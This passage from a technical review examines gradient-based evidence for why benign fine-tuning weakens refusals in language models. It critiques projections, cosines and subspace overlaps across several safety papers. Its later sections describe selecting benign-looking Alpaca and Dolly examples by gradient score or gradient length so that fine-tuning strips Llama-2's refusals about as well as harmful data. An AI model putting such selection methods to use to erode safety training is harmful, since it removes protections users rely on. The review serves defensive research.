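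w · g_i = y_i for every batch i,

where y_i is +1 for a harmful batch and −1 for a benign one. This is a system of 200 equations with 16.8 million unknowns. It has a solution whenever no gradient is a weighted sum of the others, which is the normal situation for different batches in so large a space. The argument never uses the meaning of the labels. There are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to label half of the 200 batches "harmful", and a suitable direction exists for every one of them, including the labelling that calls odd-numbered batches harmful and even-numbered ones benign.

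A plot along w would put every harmful batch exactly at 1 and every benign batch exactly at −1, but it would separate the groups just as perfectly if someone shuffled the labels and recomputed w. Any method that uses the labels to choose its projection risks showing a separation that doesn't reflect a real difference between harmful and benign gradients.

Principal components are less prone to separating the batches by chance because they are computed without the labels. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ ways to label 200 points as harmful or benign, and a straight line in a fixed plane can produce at most 39,802 of them. If harmful and benign batches separate cleanly in a plane the researcher chose in advance, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The argument weakens if the researcher looked at many layers and pairs of components before choosing the plane.

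One way to test a chosen plane is to compare it with random ones. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (2026) applies this test to a simulated neural network with 64 hidden units. The researchers scored how strongly a state's position in a plane predicted the network's response. Their chosen plane scored 0.268, higher than all of 1,000 random planes, but the plane from an ordinary principal component analysis scored 0.254. Beating random planes is therefore weak evidence for a chosen plane. It would be even weaker for gradients, because a random direction in a space with millions of dimensions usually captures almost none of the difference between the groups. Comparing the plane of PC2 and PC3 with the plane of PC1 and PC2, or of PC4 and PC5, is more informative.

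A stronger test is to compute the components, and any dividing line, from one set of batches, then project new batches that share no examples with the first set. With 50 new batches, random guessing would classify 32 or more correctly only about 3% of the time.

The position of the new points is also informative, because principal components fit the noise in the batches used to compute them. Suppose the 200 original gradients are pure noise, equally strong in all 16.8 million dimensions. Their typical coordinate on each component is then √(16,800,000/200), or about 290, times the noise in a single direction. New noise gradients have a typical coordinate equal to the noise in a single direction, so they would land in a tiny clump near the centre. Real gradients vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the coordinates of new batches shrink less. If new batches still collapse towards the centre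 on PC2 and PC3, those components mainly describe chance variation in the original sample.

Passing this test shows only that BeaverTails and Alpaca batches produce reliably different gradients, but the two groups may still have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

### Comparing panels for different models

The paper does not specify whether the four models in the SEAM figure share one set of components. If each model has its own, "PC3" can mean a different direction in every panel, and a small change in the gradients can change the plot a lot.

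Suppose that, with or without a defence, topic, answer length and style produce variances of 100, 9 and 4 along three perpendicular directions unrelated to harm. A fourth perpendicular direction separates harmful batches from benign ones. Without the defence, the group means on this direction are 1.8 and −1.8, and each group has a standard deviation of 0.6. The variance is 1.8² + 0.6² = 3.6, the smallest of the four, so the direction is PC4. With the defence, the means are 2 and −2. The variance rises to 4.36, which exceeds the 4 from style, so the direction becomes PC3. A plot of PC2 against PC3 therefore shows complete overlap without the defence and a clear gap with it, although the distance between the groups is only 11% larger.

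The axis scales in the main figure also differ between panels, so a gap of one centimetre can represent very different distances. Different scales on the two axes of a panel can also distort angles. In the Booster panel, the labels run from −6 to 6 horizontally and from −1.5 to 1.5 vertically, apparently in the same units. If the panel is square, points at (6, 1.5) and (6, −1.5) appear to form a right angle at the centre, but the true angle is 28 degrees.

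Fitting one set of components to all the models avoids the changes in meaning. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes such an analysis of the weights of 350 small models trained on data from different periods. At first the models clustered by random seed, because equivalent hidden units can appear in a different order in each model. After the researchers matched the units, the models clustered by period. The defended versions of Llama-2-7b-Chat all started from the same weights, so their parameters should already correspond.

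Computing common components for the SEAM figure would require the dot products between all 800 gradients, 200 from each of the four models. Scaling the gradients to length 1 first would keep the models with large gradients from determining the axes, which is a risk when one panel's coordinates reach the hundreds and another's the thousands. Alternatively, a researcher could compute the components from the undefended model alone and project the other models' gradients onto them. This would show how each defence changes the gradients along the original directions, but it could miss new directions that a defence creates.

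### Controls for a projection

Most of these checks need only the quantities from the earlier code. The additions below assume equal numbers of harmful and benign batches, with n batches in total:

```
y[i]     = +1 if batch i is harmful, otherwise -1
label[k] = (sum over i of y[i] * U[i,k])^2 / n

zero[k]  = -(sum over i of r[i] * U[i,k]) / sqrt(lambda[k])
inplane  = (zero[2]^2 + zero[3]^2) / m

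for a new gradient g_new:
    a[i]   = g_new · g[i]
    c[i]   = a[i] - mean(a) - r[i] + m
    new[k] = (sum over i of c[i] * U[i,k]) / sqrt(lambda[k])
```

Here `label[k]` is the squared correlation r_k² between the labels and component k, `zero` holds the coordinates of a zero gradient in the plot, and `inplane` is the share of the mean gradient's squared length that lies in the plane of PC2 and PC3. For the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1), the corresponding share on PC1 is 0, so the plot shows nothing of what the two gradients have in common.

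Shuffling the labels provides a numerical test for "inseparable". With 200 batches and random labels, label[2] + label[3] averages about 0.01 and exceeds 0.03 about 5% of the time. If the true labels give a value below 0.03, the plane shows no detectable difference between the group means, though the groups could still differ in spread or shape.

| Control | Procedure | Result that weakens the interpretation |
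|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Report the share of variation and label[k] for every component, including PC1 | PC1 separates the groups that overlap in the plot, or PC2 and PC3 have shares close to those of the next components |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random 1,000 times, repeating any search for a layer or plane each time | Shuffled labels often separate as well as the real ones |
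| Uncentred projection | Mark the zero gradient in the plot, measure angles from it, and report inplane | The groups oppose each other only around the mean, or inplane is close to 0 |
| Held-out batches | Project batches made from unused examples onto the original components | The new groups overlap or shrink towards the centre |
| Common axes | Scale all gradients to length 1 and fit one set of components to all the models | The difference between the models' panels disappears |

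## Checking the picture in the full gradient space

The explanation for damage from benign fine-tuning depends on the angle between harmful and benign gradients. Researchers can calculate this angle without a plot, using the dot products before centring, for one matrix or for the whole model. They also count the training steps that work against refusals, measure how many directions a gradient occupies, and compare the directions that two gradients occupy. Each result means little unless it is compared with the value typical of unrelated gradients.

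### The cosine between mean gradients

If the average harmful gradient and the average benign gradient have a positive cosine similarity, a small step of plain gradient descent on the benign data lowers the average harmful loss.

Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in either direction. For the 16.8 million entries of a query matrix in Llama-2-7b, that is 0.00024, and almost any measured cosine will exceed it. But this chance level is too low, because gradients vary much more along some directions than others. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the effective number of dimensions is

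d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Unrelated gradients that vary equally along 100 directions, and not at all along the rest, have cosines of about 0.1 however many parameters the model has. A shared language and prompt template can also raise the cosine between any two datasets' gradients. A more realistic reference value is the cosine between the harmful gradient and the gradient on a third dataset, such as computer code.

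Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the true mean gradients each have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and single examples scatter around them with a total variance of 36. Averaging B examples reduces this variance to 36/B. In a large space, the noise in one batch is nearly perpendicular to the noise in another, so the dot product of a harmful and a benign batch stays near 0.8 on average. But the noise raises the squared length of each batch gradient from 1 to 1 + 36/B, and the cosine falls to about

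0.8 / (1 + 36/B).

| Examples per batch | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.73 |
| 4,000 | 0.79 |

With batches of 4, these gradients look almost perpendicular, although their true means are only 37 degrees apart. A small cosine can therefore mean that the gradients are unrelated or that the batches were small.

The uncentred table K from the earlier code is enough to correct for this, provided that no two batches share examples:

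```
hh = mean of K[i,j] over pairs of different harmful batches
bb = mean of K[i,j] over pairs of different benign batches
hb = mean of K[i,j] over pairs of one harmful and one benign batch

corrected cosine = hb / sqrt(hh * bb)
```

The averages leave out the dot product of each batch with itself because the noise adds up there. In the example with batches of 4 scaled to length 1, hh and bb are about 0.1 and hb is about 0.08, so the corrected value is again 0.8. If hh or bb is close to zero, the batches in that group have almost no common direction, and the corrected value is unreliable. Repeating the calculation with some of the batches left out gives a rough estimate of the error.

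A single cosine for the whole model can also hide differences between its parts. If two parts have equally long gradients, with a cosine of 0.6 in one and −0.6 in the other, the overall cosine is 0. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore computes a separate score for each attention head, one of the units that work in parallel within a layer's attention mechanism. The score is

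O = (1 − cos) / 2,

where the cosine is between the refusal gradient and the gradient on general benchmark questions. It runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. Perpendicular gradients score 0.5, so a head with a score of 0.5 shows no conflict at all.

### Training steps that conflict with refusals

During fine-tuning, researchers can compute the refusal gradient at every step and compare it with the benign gradient that the training uses. A step conflicts with refusals if the dot product of the two is negative, because plain gradient descent on the benign data then raises the loss on refusals. Over T steps, the share of conflicting steps is

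(number of steps with g_ben · g_ref < 0) / T.

If the gradients are unrelated, the expected share is 50% in any number of dimensions. With 200 independent steps, the share would fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time by chance. The range is wider in practice because neighbouring steps resemble each other.

The share of conflicting steps also doesn't measure the size of each conflict. If 60 steps have a dot product of −1 and 40 have a dot product of 3, most steps conflict with refusals, but the dot products add up to +60, so the training as a whole should lower the refusal loss.

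*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) measured such conflicts while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on SST2, the film-review task. It plots the cosine at each step and calls it negative in "a large fraction" of steps, without giving the number. Half the steps would be negative by chance, so "a large fraction" would be consistent with unrelated gradients.

Their safety gradient also differs from an ordinary refusal gradient, because it comes from a loss with three terms. The first is the loss on refusals. The second is the same loss when the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predict a harmful request are switched off. The third penalises differences between the outputs of the intact and the altered model. An aligned model already has a low loss on refusals, so the first term probably contributes little at the start. The conflicts may therefore come mostly from the unusual demand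 to refuse without those neurons.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They report that refusal gradients occupy a low-rank subspace (a small set of directions), that the gradients of ordinary tasks span many more directions, and that the two are "often negatively correlated". They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning pushes against refusals, and they built a defence that removes the conflicting part of each step. Like "a large fraction", "often" is weak evidence unless it comes with a count well above half.

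In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about benign data. They mixed harmful examples into a fine-tuning dataset in different proportions and measured the cosine between the gradient on the mixture and a safety gradient. By default, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on SST2 with LoRA.

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
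| Cosine with the safety gradient | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that purely benign data do not conflict with safety and that the conflict grows with the harmful share. This trend is roughly what averaging the benign and harmful gradients would produce. If the two gradients were equally long and perpendicular, the end points of 0.02 and −0.16 would imply −0.03, −0.10 and −0.15 for the three mixtures. The table therefore contains little information beyond its first and last columns.

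The first column is hard to interpret because 0.02 has no error estimate. It is also either an average or a single measurement, so individual steps may differ from it. If the cosines at individual steps averaged 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about a third of the steps would conflict with refusals even though the average is near zero.

The cosines in the table also depend on which safety loss they used. In the finished method, the safety loss is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and those of the model in training. Before the first step the two models are identical, so this loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The cosines must therefore come either from later steps or from an ordinary loss on refusals, and it is unclear from the table which. Yi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also both trained LoRA matrices, whose first gradient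 is a compressed version of the gradient for the original weights, so their cosines may differ from those in the full gradient space.

### Harmful and refusal gradients

The last column of the table compares harmful data with the safety gradient, and here a negative cosine is what the loss function itself would lead one to expect. Suppose an aligned model can begin its answer to a harmful request with only two tokens: one that starts a refusal, with probability 0.98, and one that starts a compliant answer, with probability 0.02. The slopes of the loss with respect to the two tokens' scores are

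(0.98, −0.98) if the target is the compliant answer

(−0.02, 0.02) if the target is the refusal.

These point in exactly opposite directions. The text before the first token is the same in both cases, so after backpropagation the gradients are also opposite for every weight in the model. The harmful gradient is also 49 times as long as the refusal gradient. With a full vocabulary, the slopes are no longer exact opposites, and the opposition weakens further at later tokens because they follow different words. But almost any model would show some conflict between harmful and refusal gradients on the same requests, just as it would if the two answers were "tea" and "coffee".

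The strength of the opposition over whole answers is less clear. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues describe the main directions of the refusal gradient as "nearly opposite to the harmful gradients". However, the cosine of −0.16 from Yi and colleagues corresponds to an angle of 99 degrees, which is close to perpendicular. Noise could account for much of the difference. If the cosine came from training batches of 10, and single examples were as noisy as in the earlier example, the true value would be about −0.74. The correction based on pairs of different batches would show whether noise does explain much of the difference.

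### The singular values of a gradient

The gradient of a weight matrix is itself a matrix G with the same shape, 4,096 by 4,096 for a query matrix in Llama-2-7b. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces:

G = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece is a matrix of rank one. It links one direction v in the matrix's input to one direction u in its output, and the singular value σ is its length. The pieces come in falling order of size and are perpendicular to each other, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole gradient, often called its energy. The share of the energy in the first k pieces is

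E(k) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

Zhang and colleagues computed this share for refusal gradients in four aligned models.

| Pieces | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first 20 pieces hold 86–95% of the energy, compared with about 2% in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random numbers. Zhang and colleagues infer that only a few directions correct unsafe behaviour, and they use this to explain why training on a single refusal can restore a damaged model's safety.

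However, a random matrix is the wrong comparison, because a gradient on a short text has a low rank whatever the text is about. As described earlier, the gradient is a sum over tokens of δxᵀ, and each term has rank one. A sequence of T tokens therefore gives a gradient of rank T at most. With 20 tokens, the first 20 pieces hold 100% of the energy. With 40 tokens, they hold at least half, and a recipe for pancakes would do as well as a refusal. (T counts the tokens of the request and the template too, since later tokens draw on them through attention.)

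This limit also helps identify which gradient the table describes. Zhang and colleagues define the refusal gradient on one example. One of their examples pairs the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with an 11-word refusal. Even with a template, that is a few dozen tokens, so the energy share would reach exactly 1 well before 100 pieces. The reported shares at 100 pieces are between 0.95 and 0.98. For Llama-2 the share is still 0.99 at 1,000 pieces, which requires a rank above 1,000. Rounding the gradient to 16 bits cannot explain the gap, since it would add less than 0.002% to the energy. The table most likely describes the average gradient over many refusals, probably the set of 256 used elsewhere in the paper.

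If so, the result is more interesting, because 256 refusals contain thousands of tokens and the rank limit no longer forces the energy into a few pieces. Repetition still might, since 12 of the 14 refusals printed in the paper begin with "I cannot", and a shared opening concentrates the average gradient whatever the subject. The proper control is the average gradient over 256 benign answers of similar length that also share an opening, such as "Here is a". Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that the gradients of ordinary tasks span a broader space, but the comparison is fair only if both sets have the same number of tokens and equally varied wording. The two papers are also not independent, since *Safety at One Shot* has seven authors and all of them are among the ten on the later paper.

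"Low-rank" can also describe either a single gradient matrix or a set of gradients. The singular values describe only a single matrix, and two low-rank matrices can be entirely unrelated. Specifying a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank 20 takes 163,440 numbers, so different refusals can still have very different gradients. To find out whether those gradients point in similar directions, researchers need the dot products between the gradients of separate refusals, or the eigenvalues of the uncentred table K for a set of refusals. If one eigenvalue accounts for most of the total, the gradients lie near a single line in the full space.

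### Overlap between subspaces

To compare the directions of two gradients, researchers take the first k_a output directions u of one and the first k_b of the other, and collect them as the columns of matrices U_a and U_b. The overlap is

φ = ‖U_aᵀU_b‖² / min(k_a, k_b).

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between each direction in the first set and each in the second. The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one, and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

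Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, use the same measure and give its chance level. A random direction in d dimensions has on average k/d of its squared length inside a given subspace of k dimensions. For two random subspaces the expected overlap is therefore

max(k_a, k_b) / d.

Two random subspaces with 20 directions each in 4,096 dimensions overlap by 0.005. If one has 20 directions and the other has 400, the overlap is 0.10, and if the other has 3,500, it is 0.85. An overlap of 0.85 is therefore very strong evidence of a shared subspace when both have 20 directions, but it is what chance alone would produce when one has 20 and the other has 3,500.

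Zhang and colleagues compared each of three refusals with the average over 256 refusals in four models. The overlaps were between 0.75 and 0.94, lowest in Llama-2 and highest in Qwen-2.5.

Their formula divides by the smaller of the two ranks and has no stated cut-off for the number of directions. Without one, the overlap should be almost exactly 1, because the single refusals belong to the set being averaged, and the output directions of the average gradient would normally include all of theirs. The lower values suggest that the researchers kept only the main directions. With 20 directions from each gradient, the result would be far above chance, but with 1,000 from the average gradient, the chance level would be 0.24 and 0.75 would be less impressive.

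A high overlap also leaves the relation between the gradients surprisingly open, because the formula uses only the output directions u and ignores the input directions v and the signs. Three small matrices show this:

A = [1 0; 0 0]  B = [0 1; 0 0]  C = [−1 0; 0 0]

(The semicolon separates the rows.) All three have the same single output direction, (1, 0), so any two of them have an overlap of 1. But A and B have a cosine of 0, because they respond to different inputs, and A and C have a cosine of −1. The claims that refusals push the model in the same direction and that refusal and harmful gradients are nearly opposite therefore require cosines, because the overlap cannot support either one.

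### The dispute over a safety subspace

Several defences assume that safety occupies its own part of a model. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (ICLR 2026), for example, splits the weights into a safety-relevant and a safety-irrelevant component before fine-tuning. Ponkshe and colleagues (also ICLR 2026) tested the assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no such part.

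They worked with the total weight changes from training instead of gradients. The alignment update is the difference between a company's aligned model and its base model. They made a useful update by training the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems, and a harmful update by training the same aligned model on 4,000 unsafe examples from BeaverTails. If the main directions of the alignment update were specific to safety, the harmful update should lie along them more than the useful one does.

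For each matrix, they took the first k directions of the alignment update and measured the share of another update's energy that lies within them:

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is the update and P projects onto the chosen directions. The chance level is the number of chosen directions divided by the total number. The share rose in proportion to k, for the useful and harmful updates alike, and it was about the same when they used random directions. So neither update favoured the main directions of alignment.

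When the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along those directions, it still changed the model's behaviour more than a random part with the same energy. They also ran this test on updates from a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data. The table gives results for three Qwen-2.5 models with half of the directions kept. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

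| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before training | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy, random half of the update | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, main half of the update | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, full update | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Harmfulness, before training | 1.55 | 1.47 | 1.30 |
| Harmfulness, random half of the update | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
| Harmfulness, main half of the update | 1.80 | 1.69 | 1.60 |
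| Harmfulness, full update | 2.16 | 1.99 | 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues take such results to suggest that the main directions amplify learning in general, both good and bad. When they also tried removing these directions from the mixed update instead of keeping them, mathematics performance and harmfulness declined together.

The smallest model's results fit this reading best. The main half of its update raised both accuracy and harmfulness more than the random half did, and each difference was about a fifth of the full update's effect. In the 7B model, the main half added 0.12 to harmfulness and almost nothing to accuracy, which is roughly what a safety-specific subspace would produce. This is weak evidence for such a subspace, though, because the full update raised the model's accuracy by only 0.07, and each half recovered just 0.01 of that.

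The harmfulness scores are also odd for the runs that kept 99% of the directions. The update should have been almost complete, yet in these three models harmfulness rose 31–44% less than with the full update. Either the ratings are noisy or the projected models differ from the fully trained ones in some other way, so small differences in the table deserve little weight.

In a third experiment, they measured the overlap between the updates. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, and the harmful and alignment updates, which have opposite effects on safety, overlapped less. They reversed the sign of the alignment update before comparing it, but this cannot change the overlap. When they used models they had trained themselves on safe BeaverTails answers, the useful and safety updates overlapped most. The first comparison favors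 overlap between the useful and harmful updates, because both start from the same aligned model and use the same training procedure, while the alignment update comes from a company's much longer training of the base model.

Their last experiment compared the last token's activations in every layer for 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. This result is relevant to gradients because the input directions v of a gradient are combinations of the activations that enter the matrix, and *Safety at One Shot* leaves these directions out of its overlaps. But if all activations share a large average, that alone produces some overlap between any two datasets.

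The experiments are good evidence against using the main directions of an alignment update as a map of safety, but they can't establish the wider conclusion that safety has no linear subspace of its own. Keeping a quarter of the output directions of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix still keeps 4.2 million of its 16.8 million dimensions. A safety-specific set of a few hundred dimensions could lie anywhere in the full space without showing up in a projection this coarse.

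### Inseparable, opposed and orthogonal

The terms researchers use to describe the geometry of safety seem contradictory, but they often refer to different gradients in different models.

| Claim | Vectors compared | State of the model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inseparable (Wang and colleagues) | harmful and benign gradients | aligned, undefended, before fine-tuning | one query matrix, in the plane of PC2 and PC3 |
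| Opposed (Wang and colleagues) | harmful and benign gradients | after SEAM training | all parameters for the training loss, single matrices for the plots |
| Nearly opposite (Zhang and colleagues) | refusal and harmful gradients | aligned | attention and MLP matrices |
| Often negatively correlated (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) | refusal gradients and benign task gradients | aligned | subspaces of the gradients |
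| Conflicting in many steps (Gao and colleagues) | three-term safety gradient and benign gradient | during fine-tuning | LoRA matrices |
| Not conflicting, cosine 0.02 (Yi and colleagues) | safety gradient and benign gradient | aligned or during fine-tuning | LoRA matrices |
| Nearly orthogonal (*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*) | random update and a small safety-sensitive subspace | aligned, at the start of fine-tuning | all parameters, by assumption |
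| Not distinct (Ponkshe and colleagues) | finished alignment, useful and harmful updates | before and after whole training runs | each weight matrix |

The two claims by Wang and colleagues are compatible, because SEAM is designed to change the gradients of the undefended model. "Inseparable" and "often negatively correlated" can also describe the same geometry. If the refusal gradient were exactly opposite to the harmful one, any benign gradient that opposes refusals would have a positive cosine with the harmful gradient, as the proposed explanation requires. But this inference fails when the harmful and refusal gradients are only weakly opposed. If their cosine is −0.16, and the cosine between benign and refusal gradients is −0.5, the cosine between harmful and benign gradients can be anything from −0.77 to 0.93. Testing whether benign training lowers the harmful loss therefore requires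 measuring the harmful gradient itself.

The clearest disagreement is over whether purely benign data conflict with refusals. Yi and colleagues say they do not, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues say they often do. Gao and colleagues also report frequent conflict, using the same film-review task as Yi and colleagues. The models and safety losses differ, and one side reports an average while the other describes how often the cosine is negative. Publishing the cosine at every step, with the same refusal loss for each model, would probably settle the disagreement.

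*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* assumes, as an idealisation, that benign updates behave like random directions, then argues that curvature undermines this assumption. Any reliable correlation between harmful and benign gradients would also conflict with it. Even a cosine of 0.02 would be about 60 times the typical value for random directions over ten million parameters. Without an error estimate, however, we can't tell whether that cosine reflects a reliable correlation or is consistent with random directions.

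The dispute over a safety subspace comes partly from missing comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared refusals only with other refusals, so their overlaps do not show that the shared directions are specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues compared different kinds of training, but they used finished updates, which combine many steps and may not resemble the first gradients. Both could be right if refusals share directions with each other and with mathematics. A direct test would take gradients from one aligned model and compare the overlap between separate sets of refusals with the overlap between refusals and benign answers, using the same number of tokens and directions in each. Only a clearly higher overlap among the refusals would suggest directions specific to safety.

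## Testing whether the first gradients predict the damage

If the explanation is right, gradients computed before training should show which benign data will weaken a model's refusals. Researchers can test this by tracking the harmful loss and the model's answers during training. They can also use the gradients to predict which examples will do the most damage, then train on those examples to check the prediction.

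### Benign data that left refusals intact

While designing Booster, Huang and colleagues compared their SST2 run with one on harmful examples alone. Training on harmful examples sharply reduced the loss on both those examples and harmful examples the model hadn't seen, and the model's answers became harmful. When they trained on SST2 instead, the loss on both sets rose slightly and the answers hardly changed.

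This agrees with the explanation, since the harmful loss did not fall and the refusals persisted. The slight rise in that loss also suggests that the SST2 steps, taken together, went slightly against the direction that lowers it. But the explanation is meant for benign data that do damage, and SST2 did almost none here.

The mixture test by Wang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the explanation, because it uses the same model and benign dataset as the undefended panel of their gradient figure. Fine-tuning on clean Alpaca left the undefended model's harmfulness score unchanged at 5.0. When they mixed in BeaverTails examples at the same learning rate of 5e-5, the score rose to 27.5 with 5% harmful data and to 76.6 with 20%. The zero-shot score did change on clean data, from 51.6 to 51.2, so the unchanged 5.0 seems to come from a real run rather than a copied column.

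The overlap did not lead to measurable damage in the paper's test. However, an average classifier rating might not show a small loss of refusals, and a longer run might have done more harm.

### Choosing benign examples by their gradients

He and colleagues made the main early test of prediction. They gave every example z in Alpaca and Dolly the score

g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_ref,

where g_harm is the average gradient on ten requests about illegal activities with compliant answers, and g_ref the average on the same requests with refusals. They had already removed examples with openly harmful content. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat for 25 steps on the 100 examples with the highest scores and tested it on 520 harmful requests. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers rated 5 counted as successful attacks.

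The attack success rate was 66.5% after training on the selected Alpaca examples and 13.0% after training on 100 random ones. The figures for Dolly were 53.3% and 8.2%. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected Alpaca examples were about as damaging as harmful data. The scores used to select examples all came from the model before any training, so these results are good evidence that the first gradients contain information about later damage.

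However, the score uses refusal gradients as well as harmful ones. When He and colleagues ranked the examples by similarity to the harmful gradient alone, the ranking did not predict the damage. The table gives the mean attack success rate and standard deviation over five runs.

| Ranking | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful gradient only | 46.6 ± 17.2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 47.9 ± 16.1 |
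| Harmful minus refusal | 66.5 ± 5.5 | 3.8 ± 1.3 | 53.3 ± 17.4 | 17.5 ± 12.0 |

When Alpaca examples were ranked by the harmful gradient alone, those least similar to it, which should have been safest, did as much damage as the most similar, and both groups did far more than random examples. The ranking was reversed in Dolly, where the most similar examples did less damage than random ones and the least similar raised the success rate to 47.9%. He and colleagues suspect that factors not captured by similarity to harmful data also raise the success rate.

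One such factor is the probability of a refusal. Whether a model complies depends on how likely compliance is compared with refusal, and the logarithm of that ratio is

log (p_comply / p_refuse) = L_refuse − L_harm.

A step of size h on example z lowers the harmful loss by about h g(z) · g_harm and the refusal loss by about h g(z) · g_ref. The log ratio therefore rises by

h [g(z) · g_harm − g(z) · g_ref],

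which is the two-sided score times the step size. Suppose one Alpaca example has a similarity of 0.4 to the harmful gradient and 0.6 to the refusal gradient, while another has 0.2 and 0. The harmful gradient alone ranks the first example as more dangerous, although training on it favours refusals. The two-sided score ranks the second higher. Cases like the first are plausible because compliant answers and refusals follow the same requests in the same format, so their gradients can share a large part that has nothing to do with the choice between them.

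The score only approximates the formula, because He and colleagues scaled the gradients to length 1. In an aligned model the raw refusal gradient is usually much shorter than the harmful one, so the exact formula would give the refusal gradient less weight. He and colleagues also did not report the harmful loss after training, so it is unclear whether the harmful-only ranking failed because the loss did not fall as predicted or because it fell without producing compliance.

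Either way, the result is evidence against forecasting from harmful and benign gradients alone, as in the SEAM figure, because that comparison corresponds to the ranking that failed. Adding refusal gradients for the same requests takes little extra compute, and in this experiment it turned a useless forecast into a good one.

Even the good forecast may depend largely on the format of the data. The selected examples were often lists or mathematics, and He and colleagues found that rewriting random answers as lists did nearly as much damage as choosing examples by gradient. The examples selected with Llama-2-7b-Chat also weakened refusals in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Transfer to a model from another company would be surprising if the score depended mainly on the geometry of one model.

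### Forecasts without harmful gradients

He et al. showed that gradients were not essential for finding damaging examples. When they chose examples whose final activations resembled those of harmful examples, the attack success rate was 71.0% for Alpaca and 31.8% for Dolly. A later paper, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, also uses activations but selects examples without comparing them to harmful ones. The researchers sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters by activation and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random examples from one cluster. The harmfulness score was 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 examples chosen by similarity to harmful data. For Dolly, the scores were 68.7% and 52.3%, respectively.

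They conclude that data whose examples closely resemble each other are damaging, whatever the format. But they picked a cluster of list-style questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of similarity from the effect of lists. A cluster of, say, translation tasks would have been a better test. Similarity might still explain why both ends of the harmful-only ranking of Alpaca were worse than a random sample, because the examples at the extremes of any ranking tend to be alike.

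Guan and colleagues used only the length of each example's own gradient. The dot product of a gradient with itself, ‖g‖², predicts how much a step on an example lowers the loss on that same example, so a high value marks text that the model finds unusual. Since this measure favours very short answers, they changed the score to

log(‖g‖² + 1) + log(n + 1),

where n is the number of tokens in the answer. For large values this ranks examples by the product of ‖g‖² and n, which offsets the shrinking of the gradient in long answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples chosen in different ways and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Before training, the average was 1.18.

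| Examples chosen by | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Similarity to harmful minus refusal gradients | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Own gradient length, with the correction | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Gradient length predicted the damage about as well as gradient direction. A general loss of ability is unlikely to explain why the model became harmful. Its score on a test of everyday helpfulness fell from 5.40 to 3.61 after training on random Alpaca examples and to 3.85 after training on the selected ones, but only the selected examples made it harmful.

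In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found the same relation in newer models and with larger training sets. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a fifth of the dataset, and measured the attack success rate.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Gradient length closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |
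| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

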